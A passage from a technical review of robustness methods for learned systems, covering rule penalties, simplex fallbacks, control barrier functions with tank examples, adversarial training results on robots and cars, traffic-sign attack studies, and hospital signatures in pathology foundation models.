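A single method can also combine the two approaches. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) uses adversarial training in which the attack can change only the hue and amount of each dye. The method converts these changes back into an image using a physical law for how dyes absorb light, so every attacked image looks like a slide that some laboratory might produce. Accuracy at the new hospital was 93.9%, compared with 63.9% for ordinary training and 56.4% for an adversarial method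 that changed general properties such as hue, contrast and sharpness. The attack algorithm is generic, but its benefit here depended on choosing the right properties for it to change.

Hong's comparison with random stain changes is less convincing. The random changes scored 80.4% at a strength of 0.05 and 88.4% at 0.2, while Gao and colleagues got 90.5% from a similar method at a strength of 0.05 or 0.1. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap.

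Hong also derives the limits on the attack from 1,000 training images, and concludes that each stain property of a new hospital will fall within its limit with at least 95% confidence. But those images come from only three hospitals. The calculation can support a claim about further slides from those three, but not about a fourth hospital, which might use a dye unlike any of theirs.

### Rules in the training objective

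Some knowledge takes the form of a rule, such as "never accelerate towards a pedestrian". Engineers can add a rule to training as a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty grows as the model's outputs break the rule more badly, and λ sets how much the rule counts against everything else.

*Semantic loss*, from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), does this for logical rules. Its penalty is, up to a constant factor,

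penalty = −ln(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule).

Suppose a driving network must brake whenever it reports a pedestrian ahead. For one image, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a pedestrian and 0.5 to braking. Semantic loss treats the two outputs as independent, so the probability of breaking the rule is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. If training raises the braking probability to 0.75, the penalty falls to 0.22.

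But the penalty also falls to 0.22 if the braking probability stays at 0.5 and the pedestrian probability drops to 0.4, so a network can satisfy the rule by failing to report pedestrians. The ordinary loss discourages this on labelled images by penalising missed pedestrians, but nothing discourages it on unlabelled images. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) proposes a way to train on logical rules without such shortcuts.

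A penalty also has to compete with the rest of the loss. Suppose a controller for a water tank learns by imitating an operator who, at a certain level, raises the water by 0.5 m, while a safety rule allows a rise of only 0.2 m. If u is the rise that the controller chooses, and training squares both errors, it minimises

(u − 0.5)² + λ × (u − 0.2)²

for any u above 0.2. The best choice is u = (0.5 + 0.2λ)/(1 + λ). This gives 0.35 m when λ is 1, 0.23 m when λ is 9 and 0.203 m when λ is 99. Raising λ reduces the violation but never removes it. A penalty proportional to the violation itself, without the square, would give exactly 0.2 m once λ reached 0.6, though only in situations that training covers.

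In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), a neural network learned movements from demonstrations, with and without penalties for breaking rules about the path. The penalties reduced violations substantially, but slight ones remained, and the penalized movements followed the demonstrations less closely.

Penalties can often fail to enforce harder rules. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares the semantic loss penalty with a method that builds the rules into the prediction step, so that every output satisfies them. On sudoku puzzles, the networks trained with semantic loss had a consistency score of only 0.23 to 0.42, where 1 means they always followed the rules. They still solved the task somewhat better than networks trained without the penalty, so a penalty can be worth adding even if it doesn't guarantee that outputs follow the rules.

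It is also hard to check how well a penalty has worked. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that a rule expressed only in the objective ends up hidden in the network's weights. An engineer can read the rule in the training code, but has to test the trained network to find out when it follows the rule.

### A trusted fallback

Engineers can instead leave the network as it is and enforce the rule while the system runs. The *simplex architecture* does this by combining an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update controllers without stopping the system.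 Crenshaw (2008) credits Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" with setting out the general design.

The fallback can do a simpler job than the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. A car's fallback might only pull over and stop, which is much easier to verify than driving across a city.

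The monitor has to switch from the advanced controller to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. Suppose a tank overflows at 10 m, and the fallback closes the inlet valve. Closing takes 5 seconds, and the water can rise by at most 0.02 m a second, so the level may rise another 0.1 m while the valve closes. The fallback is therefore safe from any level up to 9.9 m. If the monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, the water can rise 0.2 m between checks. The monitor must therefore close the valve whenever it finds the level above 9.7 m, even if the advanced controller was about to stop filling.

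An engineer can work out this threshold for a tank by hand. A vehicle's monitor may have to calculate every state the vehicle could reach before the next check, quickly enough to act on the result. Both systems use the same general design, but engineers have to develop a new switching rule and fallback for each.

A small safe region makes the monitor switch too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by providing several fallback controllers and calculating their safe regions as conditions change. The advanced controller can then keep running in a wider range of situations.

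The fallback also must not fail for the same reason as the advanced controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a component can share its design faults, so running two identical networks gives little protection against something that neither learned to recognise. A fallback that uses a different algorithm or sensor is less likely to fail at the same time. In the tank, the monitor and the advanced controller might both read the level from the same float, and if that float sticks, the monitor will never switch to the fallback.

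### Control barrier functions

The monitor in a simplex system makes an all-or-nothing choice. A *safety filter* instead changes the advanced controller's command as little as possible, and passes safe commands through unaltered. Many safety filters rely on a *control barrier function*, a number h that measures how much margin the system has left. The system is safe while h is zero or more. The filter allows the margin to shrink only in proportion to its size:

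rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. When the margin is large, almost any command satisfies this condition. As the margin approaches zero, so does the rate at which the system may use it up.

For the 10 m tank, the margin h is 10 m minus the level, and each step may use at most 20% of it. At 9 m the margin is 1 m, so the filter allows a rise of up to 0.2 m. If the controller requests a rise of 0.5 m, the filter cuts it to 0.2 m. The filter doesn't change a request for a 0.1 m rise or any request to lower the level.

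The level is now 9.2 m and the margin 0.8 m, so the next rise can be at most 0.16 m. If the controller's commands keep exceeding the filter's limit, the margin n steps after starting at 9 m is 0.8ⁿ metres. The level is 9.89 m after ten steps and never reaches 10 m. This holds for any controller output, so nobody needs to understand the network that produces it. However, the filter must always be able to enforce its limit. If heavy rain added 0.3 m in one step at 9 m, the filter could keep the rise to 0.2 m only by draining water.

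The time between calculations also matters. The formula above assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer acts at intervals. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) explains that this makes the guarantee only approximate. Suppose α is 0.2 per second and the level is 9 m, so the filter allows the water to rise at 0.2 m per second. After one second the level is 9.2 m, as before, but if the filter doesn't recalculate for six seconds, the level reaches 10.2 m.

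A filter makes gentler corrections than simplex switching. At 9.75 m, the monitor in the earlier example closes the valve, while the filter still allows a rise of 0.05 m. But Jäger and colleagues note that filters can introduce *chattering*, rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, and that they have to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs. That problem is trivial for the tank but may not be for a robot with many joints.

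### When the sensor is wrong

The filter's guarantee applies to the measured level. Suppose the sensor reads 0.3 m too low. At a true level of 9 m it reads 8.7 m, so the filter calculates a margin of 1.3 m and allows a rise of 0.26 m. If the controller keeps requesting the largest rise the filter allows, the true level passes 10 m on the seventh step and approaches 10.3 m. The tank overflows even though the filter works as designed and every reading stays below the limit.

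An error margin repairs the guarantee. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, the filter can use the smallest margin consistent with the reading:

cautious margin = 10 − (reading + 0.3).

The true level is never above the reading plus 0.3 m, so the cautious margin is never larger than the true one. A rise of at most 20% of the cautious margin is therefore at most 20% of the true margin, and the original argument still applies. When the cautious margin is zero or less, the filter allows no rise. With the faulty sensor and a true level of 9 m, the cautious margin is 1 m and the filter again allows a rise of 0.2 m. The proof holds even if the error changes at every step, as long as it stays within 0.3 m.

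This protection reduces the tank's usable capacity. If the sensor is accurate, the filter keeps the level below 9.7 m. If the sensor reads 0.3 m too high, the filter keeps the level below 9.4 m. If the sensor reads a metre too low, the level can approach 10.7 m because the error exceeds the assumed limit. Engineers can look for such faults by comparing the level with the measured inflow and outflow, a check related to the process invariants used to protect industrial plants.

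More complex systems need the same kind of correction. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) developed a version with a guarantee that holds when measurements are imperfect, and tested it on a Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that larger safety terms generally strengthen a filter's guarantee, but that very large ones make the controller so sensitive that its commands swing widely in response to tiny changes. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), one existing method adjusts these terms automatically. But once the measurement error is large enough, the method guarantees only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe region. For the tank, that would be like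 guaranteeing a level below 10.3 m when the wall is 10 m high, so the tank could still overflow.

A better estimate can recover some of the lost capacity. *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots* (2024) adds an estimator, whose error has a known limit, to estimate unknown influences on the system while it runs. The estimator has to converge faster than the filter allows the margin to shrink, or the system could use up its margin before the estimate is accurate.

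### What the designer needs to know

Each of these methods turns a piece of knowledge into protection, and each fails in its own way when the knowledge is wrong.

| Method | What the designer needs to know | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted augmentation | Which site differences are irrelevant, and how to change them without changing anything else | The model ignores a useful clue or keeps relying on a useless one |
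| Rule as a penalty | How to express the rule in terms of the model's outputs, how much weight to give it, and which situations training must cover | The model breaks the rule slightly, finds a shortcut or breaks the rule in new situations |
| Simplex architecture | A fallback that is safe from a known set of states, and how far the system can move between checks | The monitor switches too late, or so often that the advanced controller is of little use |
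| Control barrier function | Which states are safe, how each command changes the state, and the largest possible measurement error | The system crosses the limit while its readings look safe |

This knowledge can also go out of date. If the plant's owner installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the water can rise 0.4 m between checks and another 0.2 m while the valve closes. The simplex monitor would have to switch at 9.4 m. If it kept its old threshold of 9.7 m, the level could reach 10.3 m, even with the network, the fallback and the sensor all working as before.

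## What has been found in robots and self-driving vehicles?

A robot acts on its networks' outputs, so researchers can judge a defence by whether the robot still does its job. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, using a small four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network detects hand gestures in camera images, and these gestures switch the robot between idle and active. When the robot is active, another network converts distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into movement commands.

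### Adversarial training on a small robot

The team fine-tuned the gesture network on 1,825 images, using adversarial training in which the attack could change each colour value by at most 0, 1 or 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A limit of 0 is ordinary training. They then ran each version on the robot in seven scenarios, including direct sunlight and a person in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that changed the robot's mode.

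| Limit in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean accuracy | Misread gestures that changed the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

At a limit of 2, the robot misread gestures in all seven scenarios. It became unreliable without gaining protection even against changes this small, which people cannot see. About 45% of the images in the dataset show no command, so a network that always answered "idle" would have beaten the 32.5% in the table. The team used a single-step attack and adjusted only the last few layers of the network, so the failure may be partly due to a weak training set-up.

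The table also shows that accuracy and behaviour can be only loosely connected. When the limit increased from 0 to 1, the error rate on clean images rose from 1.6% to 7.2%, but the number of harmful misreadings stayed at two. With so few events, chance could easily hide a real difference.

### Safety rules that were too strict

For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues developed *safety-domain training*, which extends adversarial training to any region of inputs that an engineer chooses:

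min over θ of [average loss on the training data + λ × average over i of (max over x in Dᵢ of L(f_θ(x), zᵢ))].

Each Dᵢ is a set of possible inputs, zᵢ is the output required for every input in that set, and λ is the weight on the rule term. If each Dᵢ is a small region around a training example and zᵢ is that example's label, the rule term is the usual adversarial training objective. In this study, the sets contained scans with an obstacle just ahead, and the required output was any command except moving forward. The team used interval bounds to guarantee that the network met this requirement.

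| The network must not move forward if | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| (no rule) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| three neighbouring distances are at most 20 cm and all others at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| one distance is at most 20 cm and all others at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| one distance is at most 20 cm and all others at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule did best, although an attack could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm in front of it. Lechner and colleagues take this as evidence against adversarial training in robots. But the rules were tailored, since someone chose the 20 cm, the number of distances and the directions to check. The result is therefore at least as much evidence against over-strict specifications.

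The network trained with the strictest rule probably learned never to move forward. The examples were spread evenly over seven commands, three of which move the robot forward. A network that never chose those three could be right on at most four sevenths of the examples, or 57.1%, and this one scored 57.3% on its training data. Never moving forward satisfies any rule about collisions ahead, just as a driving network can satisfy a rule about braking for pedestrians by not reporting them.

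The rules also protect less than they seem to. The guarantee does not apply if any other distance in the scan exceeds the limit of 3 or 4 m, so it may not cover a post in the middle of a large hall. The rules do not stop the robot from reversing into something either.

A runtime guard could enforce the same idea without retraining. If three neighbouring distances ahead were at most 20 cm, it would replace a forward command with "stay". The guard would take a few lines of code, work in a large hall and leave every other decision unchanged. Lechner and colleagues did not test such a guard. With it, the robot might still have got stuck in the narrow hallway, one of the two scenarios in which even the loosest rule failed.

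The paper also includes a theorem that safety-domain training tends to leave larger errors outside the chosen regions than inside them. This matches the robot's behavior, because the networks with the two looser rules failed only when the robot was moving forward. But the proof assumes that the loss on ordinary data is at least as high as the limit enforced inside the regions, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment is better evidence, though it is small, with 2,705 training scans, one robot and seven scenarios.

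### Larger networks and later results

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models to see whether newer techniques had solved the problem. The techniques came close to solving it for gestures. The table compares a ResNet50, the type of network used in 2021, with ViT-Large, a vision transformer with about 13 times as many weights. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps. The team collected the new images separately to imitate real use.

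| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, adversarial (limit 2) | 55.3% | 76.0% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial (limit 8) with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

In weight perturbation, training disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm these newer methods do to ordinary accuracy still outweighs their benefits by an order of magnitude. The model in the last row does not fit that conclusion well. It withstood most of the attacks and was no less accurate on new images than the same transformer with ordinary training, though it was about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of any type, which scored 94.1%. A stronger attack would probably lower the 89.7%. The team estimated that the robot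 needs an accuracy above 90%, so the model falls just short.

Their pessimism fits the driving results much better. Here the networks steered a simulated car from camera images, after training on roads in summer and winter. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road. None of the networks trained adversarially with high limits could drive safely. The team also ran 200 tests in autumn and at night, which the training data did not include. Adversarial training made every type of network worse in these tests, especially in autumn, contrary to the hope of people who favour generic methods that such methods will help with conditions nobody planned for.

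Larger networks were only slightly more accurate under the LiDAR rules. With 16 times as many weights, the best network with a guarantee reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the best one without a guarantee. Under the strictest rule, accuracy stayed between 51% and 54% at every size, as one would expect if all these networks had stopped commanding forward movement.

Adversarial training looks better in a recent test on object detectors for driving. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a detector on images of stop signs with adversarial patches, printed patterns that hide the sign from the detector. Its mean average precision on ordinary images fell only from 56.2% to 53.9%. The share of images in which an attack succeeded, averaged over four attacks on stop signs, fell from 66% to 16%. So the large losses found in 2021 can be avoided, at least when the designer knows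 which object an attacker will choose.

### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

A patch that hides a stop sign in most camera frames does not necessarily make a car run the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how such detection failures affect driving. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, placed them at the roadside and filmed them along the direction of driving, from 45 m away down to 4 m. They recorded how often each detector identified the sign at each distance, then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates, using a realistic tracker, planner and controller for the rest of the driving system.

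The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2%. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of them made the car cross the stop line in any case where it stopped for an unaltered sign.

The 71.2% success rate is mostly an artefact of averaging over distance. The detector in that test, YOLO v2, could not detect an unaltered sign from more than 20 m away. Five of the nine distance bands were beyond 20 m, so the attack had a success rate of almost 100% in each of them whether or not it had any effect. Scored the same way, an unaltered stop sign is "hidden" 66.4% of the time, so the attack itself added about 5 percentage points.

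With better detectors, the car usually detected the stop sign before it had to brake. At 30 mph it needed about 15 m to stop, and under one attack the newer YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. The tracker kept track of the sign through the few frames in which the detector missed it.

These results are reassuring only about the attacks as first published. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the car ran the stop sign in 43 of 60 runs. Attackers can therefore gain as much as defenders from tailoring their methods to the task, and testing a defence only against generic attacks is not a hard test.

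The absence of violations also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another. With hard braking of 6 m/s², it never succeeded, because a car that stops in a shorter distance can detect the sign later and still stop in time. Harder braking protected the car without any change to the detector, although sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind.

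Attacks on pedestrian detection were more dangerous than attacks on stop-sign detection. A published attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs in its original form and 82% after it was redesigned. The stop-sign results therefore don't show that attacks on perception rarely matter.

### Sign memory in commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign recognition of four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, because simulated cars may differ from those on sale. They built three published attacks against two public detectors and tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars. Not every car recognises both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, three times each.

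In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack had no effect. In the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring these attacks from one research model to another.

Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance alone.

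The team then found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it, whereas a normal tracker drops an object within about three seconds. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. The three cars responded as if the sign were still there.

Memory makes it hard to hide a sign and easy to fake one. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds on each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time. To plant a false one, it needs to succeed only once:

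chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ and chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and five chances, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking works 96.9%. A test that averaged over frames would give 50% for both.

The formulas assume that the chances of success at different distances are independent, which is doubtful for a patch that stays in the same place under the same light. If success at one distance guaranteed success at all the others, both figures would be 50%. The real chance of hiding a sign would therefore lie between 3.1% and 50%, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

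The number of chances also depends on speed. For safety, the tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 m, so if it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 20 chances. At 25 mph it has about four. If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding each time, independently, it would hide the sign on every chance 12% of the time at 5 mph but 66% at 25 mph. The slow tests may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

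Sign memory also doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it withstood every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Perhaps most of the attacks didn't work on the cars' detectors, which differ from the public models used to design the attacks.

Sign memory is a problem-specific method that helps with robustness, whether or not its designers intended it to. It relies on signs staying still, so applying it to pedestrians would be dangerous. A single false detection can also stay in the car's memory until the car has passed the spot.

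### Defences tested on the whole vehicle

Adversarial training protects best against attacks that resemble the training examples. AdROD is designed to avoid this limitation. For each camera frame, it generates up to ten random variants of the detector. Each variant rearranges the image's pixels differently before processing them, so a pattern that fools one variant often fails on others. The variants are trained only on ordinary images, so the defence is generic with respect to attacks. Wu and colleagues compared AdROD with the detector trained on attacked stop signs. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks on each kind of object.

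| Attacked object | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 66% | 16% | 19% |
| Traffic light | 59% | 36% | 15% |
| Car | 89% | 56% | 27% |
| Person | 64% | 66% | 13% |

Adversarial training was slightly better on stop signs, but it gave no protection to people. AdROD worked on all four objects. It kept its advantage when the attacker knew everything about the defence except the random numbers. The most successful attack of this kind raised the attack success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%.

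Running ten variants takes about 13 times as long as running one detector. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, the ten variants processed only 5.4 frames a second. The team therefore added an on-demand version that starts the variants only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. This version relies on knowledge about driving, namely that real objects usually shrink or slide out of view before they disappear. It ran at 68.7 frames a second when nothing was wrong and averaged 13.9 under attack.

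Wu and colleagues then tested both versions in a simulated car approaching a stop sign with a patch on it. Up to 35 km/h, neither version missed a stop. At 40 km/h, the continuous version still missed none, but the on-demand version occasionally did, because the car had too few frames to notice the sign before it vanished. These misses became more common when perception slowed to 5 to 10 frames a second. The undefended car missed more than half of its stops at 40 km/h in one setting, and more than 10% even when the patch was adjusted to blend in with the surrounding light.

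The simulation did not include the adversarially trained detector. This detector would quite possibly also have stopped the car every time, since the attacks on stop signs rarely fooled it. The closed-loop test therefore shows that AdROD is better than no defence, but the case for preferring it to adversarial training relies on results for single images.

AdROD was also less effective with an unfamiliar camera. In the team's outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the continuous version. In footage from a vehicle security competition, where the camera had a wider view and the sign looked smaller, the attack succeeded in 22% to 31%. Some of the variants' protection seems to depend on the conditions in which the team developed them.

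AdROD defends only against attacks that hide objects. These are already the hardest attacks to carry out on a car with sign memory, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. AdROD could therefore add protection where such a car needs it least. Defending against fake signs would require another method, such as checking signs against a map or another sensor.

### A safety controller and an attack detector

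The driving task in *AdROD* was a single stop. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving systems on a 1.1 km route in simulated traffic while their cameras were disrupted by blur, coloured stripes of the kind that electromagnetic signals can cause, or small digital changes. Of the two systems, Interfuser and Transfuser, only Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions. Both go from sensor data to a planned path with few intermediate steps that an engineer could inspect.

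The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, for example, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser (with safety controller) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th frame blurred | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th frame blurred | 18 | 26 |
| Every frame blurred | 0.1 | 1.5 |

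The safety controller appears to help, but it makes Interfuser too cautious when there is no interference. Interfuser stopped unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Across all 18 combinations of interference that the team tried, Transfuser scored an average of 35 and Interfuser 57. Interfuser would be the better choice in a city with constant interference, but Transfuser would be better in one with almost none.

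These scores are noisy because they come from one route. For example, Interfuser sometimes scored 100 with stripes across its images, higher than its score with clean ones. The two systems also differ in more than the safety controller, so the controller may not explain all of the difference in their scores. But the collapse under continuous blur is much too large to be noise, and it happened while the LiDAR and other sensors were working normally. A system with a second sensor will therefore not necessarily rely on it when the first one fails.

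Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that warns of interference. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras with one another, and the current frame with the previous one, because interference tends to make them inconsistent. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly and distinguished the three kinds of interference. A method trained only on clean images could partly distinguish blurred images from clean ones, but not images with the other kinds of interference.

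The test used the same three kinds of interference as the training, so the perfect score does not show how well the detector would handle other kinds. The test set also contained only 1,780 clean examples. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 1,780 independent tests is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that rate would produce about two false alarms a minute. If each one made the car pull over, the detector could cause more trouble than the attacks. The team suggests a safe stop as a possible response but did not connect the detector to a car, so its effect on driving is unknown.

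### Fog, glare and missing frames

Most of this research concerns attacks, but poor visibility is a more ordinary danger and already appears in official records. In October 2024, the American regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, after four reported crashes in which cars had entered areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The reports show that any robustness claim about such a system should cover glare and dust, but they can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in fog, because nobody knows how many foggy miles it drove without a crash.

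NHTSA set out to examine whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Zoox likewise responded to its robotaxi's smoke incident by improving smoke detection. Most generic methods instead try to keep object detection accurate as the image gets worse. In thick enough fog, however, the image no longer contains the pedestrian, and no training can recover them.

A car that knows how far it can see can simply slow down. To stop within a visible distance R, its speed v must satisfy

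v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ R,

where t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. With t = 1 s and a = 6 m/s², a car that can see 40 m ahead can safely drive at up to 60 km/h. If it can see only 20 m, the limit is 38 km/h. On a slippery road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the limit at 20 m falls to 30 km/h. This rule covers stationary obstacles only, but it works for fog, smoke and dust without any examples of them. It does depend on honest estimates of visibility and grip, and a camera blinded by glare may overestimate both.

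Benchmarks give little reason to expect one generic model to cope with all weather. The earlier tests of path-planning models showed that a model can rank well on clean images and badly in snow. A company therefore has to test in the weather its cars will drive in, whichever method it uses.

Sensors can also fail by delivering images late or not at all. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) dropped or delayed camera frames on a small research car. This cut its frame rate by about 75% but hardly changed the steering, which deviated by less than 0.1 on their scale. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor caused a deviation of 0.27 and left the frame rate almost unchanged. A monitor that checks only whether frames arrive on time would detect the missing or late frames but not the false lane lines, which affected the steering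 more.

The missing frames were harmless partly because the car was slow. It drove at 1 to 2 m/s, and its camera normally supplied 30 frames a second. At a quarter of that frame rate, a car moves 20 cm between frames at 1.5 m/s and 2 m at 15 m/s. A tracker that drops an object after nine missed frames would also take 1.2 seconds to do so instead of 0.3. Limits set in frames therefore correspond to longer times and distances when a camera slows down, and engineers can avoid this by setting them in seconds or metres.

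## What has been found in medical devices?

Medical devices involve very different problem classes. A classifier that looks for cancer in tissue images judges each image separately, and a doctor can often check the result before anyone acts on it. An insulin controller acts every few minutes, sometimes while its user is asleep, and each dose affects later readings. The best-documented danger in imaging is moving a system to a different hospital, while most research on insulin delivery concerns faults and attacks inside the control loop.

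### How hospitals differ

Before a classifier can examine a tumour, someone has to remove a tissue sample, and a laboratory has to slice, stain and scan it. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that hospitals differ at each of these steps in ways unrelated to the disease.

Hospitals also treat different patients, so a model can learn to associate a laboratory's style with a diagnosis. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an extreme case in The Cancer Genome Atlas, the collection used to train the kidney classifier discussed earlier. Each site code stands for one type of cancer at one institution, so a model that recognises the site can identify the cancer type without using any features of the cells.

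Such an association can outweigh the evidence in the tissue. Suppose normal patches outnumbered tumour patches nine to one in one hospital's training slides, and a new patch from that hospital contains cells that are four times as common in tumours as in normal tissue. A model that combines the two pieces of evidence puts the odds of a tumour at 4 × 1/9, a probability of 31%, and classifies the patch as normal. Without the hospital's signature, and with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, the probability would be 80%. The 31% estimate is correct as long as the hospital's mix of patches stays the same, but far too low if the hospital starts to send mainly suspicious tissue.

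The same 2026 paper also cites a controlled study in which different scanners digitised the same slides. The models' probabilities shifted between scanners, although AUROC stayed largely stable. A hospital that orders a further test when the probability exceeds a fixed threshold could therefore test different patients after changing scanners.

### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Many recent classifiers rely on a *pathology foundation model*, a large network pretrained on tissue images, often from millions of slides. It converts each patch of tissue into a list of numbers called features, and developers train a smaller classifier on those features for each task. Kömen and colleagues note that this kind of pretraining captures any difference between images, including technical ones. The features may therefore not be robust, even though the training data is varied.

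*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that all strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on the models misidentified the cancer type, the errors were traceable to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

The 2026 study by Kömen and colleagues extended this to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. According to BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the study, the hospital an image came from could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

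A model can encode the hospital without relying on it, so accuracy at naming the hospital does not measure the danger directly. The study's *robustness index* compares the two influences by examining which patches have the most similar features:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of pairs of neighbouring patches with the same tissue class but different hospitals, and OS is the number with different classes but the same hospital. If SO is 60 and OS is 20, the index is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that tissue and hospital have equal influence, and 1 means that no neighbours match by hospital alone. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports values from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69.

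The index seems to matter in practice, since Kömen and colleagues found that models with low scores generalised less well and made potentially dangerous errors. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different measure, which ranks 20 models in much the same order on three datasets. A hospital can therefore learn something about a model from tests at other hospitals, although a good rank does not mean the model is safe.

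Some results are better. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Preparing a few such slides could be a cheap precaution for a laboratory.

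### Removing the signature

The simplest corrections leave the foundation model unchanged. *Stain normalisation* adjusts the colours of each slide towards a common standard. *Batch correction* instead adjusts the features so that those from different hospitals have similar statistics. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found that even combining the two left some loss of performance between hospitals.

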